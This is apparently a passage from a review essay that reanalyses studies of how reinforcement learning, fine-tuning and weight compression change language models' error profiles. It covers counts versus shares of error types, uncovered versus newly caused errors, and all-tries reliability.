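The Tuned Lens showed about the same gain as the probe on two tasks and a little over half as much on the third, which suggests that training changed more than what the probe measures. The shortfall is largest for Gemma on the factual questions after rejection sampling, where the probe showed a CIA increase of 0.241 and the Tuned Lens only 0.066. Much of the most impressive improvement may therefore be specific to the probe.

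The second tools aren't fully independent of the first. The researchers trained the hint probe on how the hint changed the model's answers, which is almost what the second tool measures. The second tool is therefore weak evidence that the probe works well, but it is still a useful check on behaviour, because a model can't pass it just by rearranging its hidden states. For multiplication, they chose the attention heads that best predicted the results of the number-changing test on the original model.

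They also intervened directly on each model before and after training. Among multiplication problems where the labels had moved toward agreement, changing a partial product altered the output in 29.0% of cases before training and 72.0% afterwards. This is strong evidence that the model had started to use its written working, but the comparison exaggerates the change. The researchers selected these problems partly because the probe's reading had changed, so some increase would appear even if the model only varied from one run to the next. Across the whole test set, which avoids this bias, the increase was smaller. On the factual questions and the hint task, similar interventions had about the same effect before and after training, which is consistent with training having changed only the reports.

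## How training changes the errors that remain

A rise in a model's accuracy from 60% to 70% after training shows that some errors have gone, but not which ones. Training aimed at calculation errors, for example, may have reduced those errors or different ones. To find out, researchers label the model's failures before and after training and compare the two error profiles. The comparison is unreliable if the labels are wrong, and it is easy to misread even if they are right.

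### Counts and shares

Suppose a model makes 50 factual errors and 50 arithmetic errors on a test. After training, it makes 10 factual errors and the same 50 arithmetic errors. Arithmetic's share of the errors has risen from 50% to 83%, although the model's arithmetic is no worse. Comparing the number of errors of each type, on the same problems and with the same number of attempts, is safer than comparing shares.

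Some papers report only the share of failures that each type of error accounts for. *Learning to Refine* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that writes database queries. In an untrained version, 57% of failures occurred because the query wouldn't run or the agent refused to write one. After training, 72.5% of failures came from faulty logic. The paper calls this a shift to higher-quality failures, but the shares don't show whether faulty logic became more or less common.

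In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on synthetic physics problems with reinforcement learning and another with supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions. Each version then attempted 80 new problems 100 times. The paper's results imply that wrong attempts fell from 1,378 to 480 on the 20 problems where reinforcement learning helped most, and from 1,499 to 493 on the 20 where fine-tuning helped most.

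A judge model labelled the major errors in these attempts. The table shows the results for fine-tuning, with counts worked out from the published rates. "Executional" errors are mistakes in turning a formula into code.

| Error type | Per wrong attempt, before | Per wrong attempt, after | Number before | Number after | Fall in number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.51 | 0.44 | 764 | 217 | 72% |
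| Mathematical | 0.37 | 0.48 | 555 | 237 | 57% |
| Logical | 0.28 | 0.30 | 420 | 148 | 65% |
| Executional | 0.19 | 0.29 | 285 | 143 | 50% |

Three of the four types became more frequent per wrong attempt, but the total number of each type fell by at least half. Factual errors also fell most with reinforcement learning, from 0.59 to 0.37 per wrong attempt and from about 810 to 180 in total. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) similarly reports that, on probability problems, models generally made fewer mistakes in copying numbers from the question after reinforcement learning, but only slightly fewer arithmetic errors.

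Woodward and colleagues conclude that training mainly improved the model's knowledge of physics. That is plausible, but their "factual" category also includes misreading the question and contradicting an earlier result, neither of which is a gap in knowledge. They also chose the problems on which the model had improved most, which exaggerates the gains and leaves out any on which it got worse. Across all 80 problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 39.4% to 54.1%, so wrong attempts fell by about 24%, compared with 65% on the selected problems.

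Comparing correct and wrong attempts can similarly mislead. After reinforcement learning, the model's average number of self-corrections rose from 12.9 to 20.6 in correct attempts and fell from 31.4 to 27.7 in wrong ones. The average over all attempts barely changed. Woodward and colleagues interpret this as the model moving its self-correction to problems it can solve. But the model now solves harder problems, which probably need more corrections, so the average for correct attempts could rise even if the model corrected itself about as often on each problem as before.

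### Errors removed, uncovered and caused

Training can remove an error, uncover one that was already there, or cause a new one. It uncovers an error when fixing one fault lets the model get far enough for another to show. For example, a program with a missing bracket and a wrong formula won't run at all. Once the model has learned to close its brackets, the program runs, and the wrong formula gives a wrong result. Uncovered and new errors both make an error type more common, so an increase can be a sign of progress or of damage.

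One way to tell them apart is to count the later error only among attempts that got far enough to make it. *From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026) reports a model's errors before and after fine-tuning to call software tools. The share of outputs too badly formed for a program to read fell from 80.7% before training to 0.76% after. The last two columns of the table divide each error rate by the share of readable outputs.

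| Error | All outputs, before | All outputs, after | Readable outputs, before | Readable outputs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented a tool | 0.04% | 24.7% | 0.2% | 24.9% |
| Chose the wrong function | 3.3% | 23.6% | 17.1% | 23.8% |
| Gave the wrong arguments | 5.4% | 20.2% | 28.0% | 20.4% |

All three errors became much more common overall, but wrong arguments became less common among readable outputs, so training seems to have uncovered those errors rather than caused them. Invented tools went from almost none of the readable outputs to a quarter of them, which suggests training caused many of these errors. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the few outputs that were readable before training may have been for easier requests.

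The same calculation helps with a study of hardware code. In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two related models, K2-Think-SFT and K2-Think, to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. K2-Think had already undergone general reinforcement learning. Each model attempted each of 156 problems ten times before the Verilog training and ten times after it.

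| Result | K2-Think-SFT, before | K2-Think-SFT, after | K2-Think, before | K2-Think, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | 22.3% | 11.6% | 18.8% | 10.3% |
| Compiles but behaves wrongly | 13.1% | 16.6% | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| Passes all tests | 64.5% | 71.8% | 67.1% | 73.1% |
| Wrong behaviour, as a share of programs that compile | 17% | 19% | 17% | 19% |

With this kind of training, the share of programs that compile rose by 10.7 points for K2-Think-SFT, and the pass rate rose by 7.3 points, about two thirds as much. These results are more encouraging than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the training merely teaches models to write programs that compile. Among programs that compile, the rate of wrong behaviour rose only slightly, which would be expected if the newly compiling programs were mostly for harder problems. Compile errors had therefore probably hidden most of the extra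 functional errors before training.

The conclusion fits one of the fine-tuned models even less well. Programs that compiled but behaved wrongly rose from 24.1% of attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 28.5% by CodeV-R1-Distill-7B, a version fine-tuned on hardware code. But among programs that compiled, the share that behaved wrongly fell from 67% to 30%, so fine-tuning seems to have improved a lot besides syntax.

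### Thirty lost problems

Total scores can also hide losses. If a model starts solving 40 new problems but stops solving 30 others, its score rises by only 10. To find such losses, Liu and colleagues compared each problem's most common result over the ten attempts before and after training. K2-Think still solved all 107 problems it had solved before. K2-Think-SFT no longer solved 30 of the problems it had solved before, and it now failed 13 of those on every attempt. Liu and colleagues suggest that K2-Think's earlier reinforcement learning protected it from these losses.

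A mistake in matching up the problems may be a better explanation. The table compares the results Liu and colleagues report with those expected from K2-Think-SFT's overall error rates if each problem's earlier result were paired with the later result of a randomly chosen problem.

| Change in result | Random pairing | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 76 | 76 |
| Improved | 47 | 46 |
| Got worse | 32 | 34 |
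| Solved before but not after | 28 | 30 |

The match is very close. Real results should look very different, because a model usually finds many of the same problems hard before and after training. For K2-Think, 135 of the 156 problems stayed in the same category. Liu and colleagues also report that average accuracy changed little on problems a model had solved in at least 80% of attempts, which is hard to reconcile with so many losses. Unless someone checks the pairing, the 30 lost problems are weak evidence that reinforcement learning makes models forget.

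### From planning errors to execution errors

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tracked the errors of several language and vision-language models during training, mainly on mathematics. GPT-4o assigned each failure one of four causes, which the researchers then grouped into planning errors, such as a flawed approach, and all other errors, such as miscalculations. In every model, the number of planning errors fell more than the number of other errors. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the number of other errors didn't fall.

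Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps mainly by improving strategy, but their curves show error counts, which tend to fall more for the more common type of error. If a model makes 80 planning errors and 20 others, halving both removes 40 planning errors and 10 others. Each failed attempt also gets only one label, so an attempt with a bad plan and a miscalculation may count as a planning error until the plan improves, and as a miscalculation after that. Qwen may therefore have improved at calculation while its count of other errors stayed flat.

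The researchers used their finding to design a training method called HICRA. It identifies planning tokens by looking for phrases that occur in many different solutions, such as "let's try a different approach". If a token's ordinary advantage is A, a planning token gets

A + 0.2 × |A|

HICRA modifies a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. With two successes in eight attempts, this version gives each correct attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. HICRA changes these to 0.90 and −0.20 for planning tokens, so it reduces the penalty on those tokens in failed attempts, even when a bad plan caused the failure.

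For each of five language models, training with HICRA gave a higher average score on six mathematics benchmarks than training with GRPO, by 0.5 to 4.1 percentage points. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the errors that remained after each method, so it is unknown whether HICRA removed more planning errors than GRPO did. They also didn't try boosting an equal number of other tokens for comparison. HICRA and an earlier method, ORZ, have identical scores for Qwen2.5-7B on four of the six benchmarks, which may be a copying mistake.

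### From early steps to late ones

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, avoided one of these problems by comparing errors on the same questions. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on invented biographies, so that none of the facts could have been in its earlier training data. Each test question required a chain of facts, some learned in training and some from a text supplied with the question. For instance, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a company's chief editor, with the editor named in the text and the other facts learned in training.

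One version of the model first learned to recall facts and to read them from a text as separate skills. Another learned directly from questions that required both skills. Both versions then underwent reinforcement learning on these combined questions. For questions that a model failed both before and after reinforcement learning, the researchers found the first wrong step. The table shows the average position of that step in the chain and how often it involved recalling a fact rather than reading one.

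| Model | Position of first error | Errors in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Component skills only | 18.5% | 14% |
| Component skills, then reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 70% |
| Combined questions only | 54.5% | 10% |
| Combined questions, then reinforcement learning | 45.0% | 14% |

Reinforcement learning moved the typical first error from near the start of the reasoning chain to near the end when the model already had the component skills, but changed little when it didn't. Accuracy would not show the progress on these questions, because the model still got every one of them wrong.

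Training probably uncovered the late recall errors by fixing failures at earlier steps. It could also have made the model worse at recalling facts, and Cheng and colleagues don't rule this out. They could test it by prompting the model for each missing fact on its own, before and after reinforcement learning. Training caused the error if the model could recall the fact before but not after, and only uncovered it if the model couldn't recall the fact either time.

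### Removing planted errors without a diagnosis

In most studies, nobody knows exactly what was wrong with the model at the start. For *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) planted the errors themselves. They read incorrect reasoning traces by OLMo-2-1B, a very small model, and identified six types of error, such as using the wrong operation or forgetting a step. A program inserted these errors into correct solutions to GSM8K problems and carried each mistake through the later steps. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions in 360 variations, which differed in the type of error, its position and the share of corrupted examples.

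Average accuracy was 13.8% after fine-tuning on fully corrupted data and 43.6% after fine-tuning on correct data. Ordinary GRPO, which used no information about the planted errors, then raised every version of the model to about 60%. The lowest-scoring version ended only 1.8 points below the one fine-tuned on correct solutions. A problem counts as solved if either of two tries succeeds.

This is evidence against the need for a diagnosis, at least for recently learned errors that lead to wrong answers. Errors learned from the original training data may be harder to remove. Misra and colleagues also measured only final answers, not how often the planted errors still appeared in the traces.

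### Compressing a model's weights

Compressing a model, which alters its weights without further training, can also change its error profile. In Oladri and colleagues' study, storing weights in 4 bits instead of 32 lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 percentage points on any of four benchmarks. But the share of Llama-3.2-3B's wrong answers that the judge model attributed to skipped steps rose from 44% to 78%.

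Here the change in shares reflects a real change in counts. The model gave about 800 wrong answers to 2,000 questions before compression and 840 afterwards, so the number attributed to skipped steps rose from roughly 350 to 655. It is still doubtful that compression made the model skip more steps, because its right answers with incomplete reasoning fell from 32.0% to 19.2%. In Llama-3.1-8B, they fell from 29.9% to 13.8% with 16-bit weights, a mild form of compression that should hardly affect the output.

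Some of these changes may be due to how the judge labeled the errors, as with "confidence snowballing". The decline in confidence snowballing can account for less than half of the increase in step-skipping. The rest must have come from the other two categories of wrong answer. The judge labeled those two categories inconsistently, with separate passes agreeing on only 39% and 8% of cases.

### Success on every try

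Neither these error profiles nor the studies of targeted training show whether a model has become reliable. The studies usually report average accuracy, and the papers on STAT, SwS, LEMMA and FPRT don't report how often the trained model solves the same problem on every one of several tries. *RESCUE* used reworded problems to test the effect of switching components off, not of training them. Terminology can also obscure this lack of evidence. For example, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, uses "reliability" to mean single-try accuracy.

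One model can be more accurate than another but less reliable. On the auditing tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passes 33% of single tries and GLM-5.2 passes 29%, but DeepSeek passes all eight tries on only 2% of tasks, compared with 16% for GLM.

*Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) reports results from repeated tries by a model fine-tuned to plan physical tasks. On two test sets, the model passed 85.4% and 91.4% of single tries, but passed all ten tries on only 61.0% and 76.3% of tasks. The paper doesn't give these figures for the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

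The best before-and-after evidence on rewording comes from models given general training. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reworded 100 competition problems in three ways and gave each model 16 tries at each wording. The table shows the share of problems that a model solved at least once in each of the three wordings.

| Model | Before further training | After fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions | Developer's released version |
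|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26% | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 65% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 5% | 21% | 20% |

The released Qwen models also learned from larger models' predictions on the Qwen models' own attempts, while the released DeepSeek model was trained with reinforcement learning. Training clearly helped the models handle new wordings, but a model that solves each wording only once in 16 tries is far from reliable.

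Researchers could often measure reliability from attempts they have already run. SwS and failure-prefix conditioning were both tested with 32 attempts per question on at least some benchmarks. If c of n attempts at a question are right, the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all right is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a question with 24 right answers out of 32, the estimated chance of eight right answers in a row is 7%. Averaging this chance over all the questions, before and after training, would show whether a diagnosis had made the model more reliable than its matched control.
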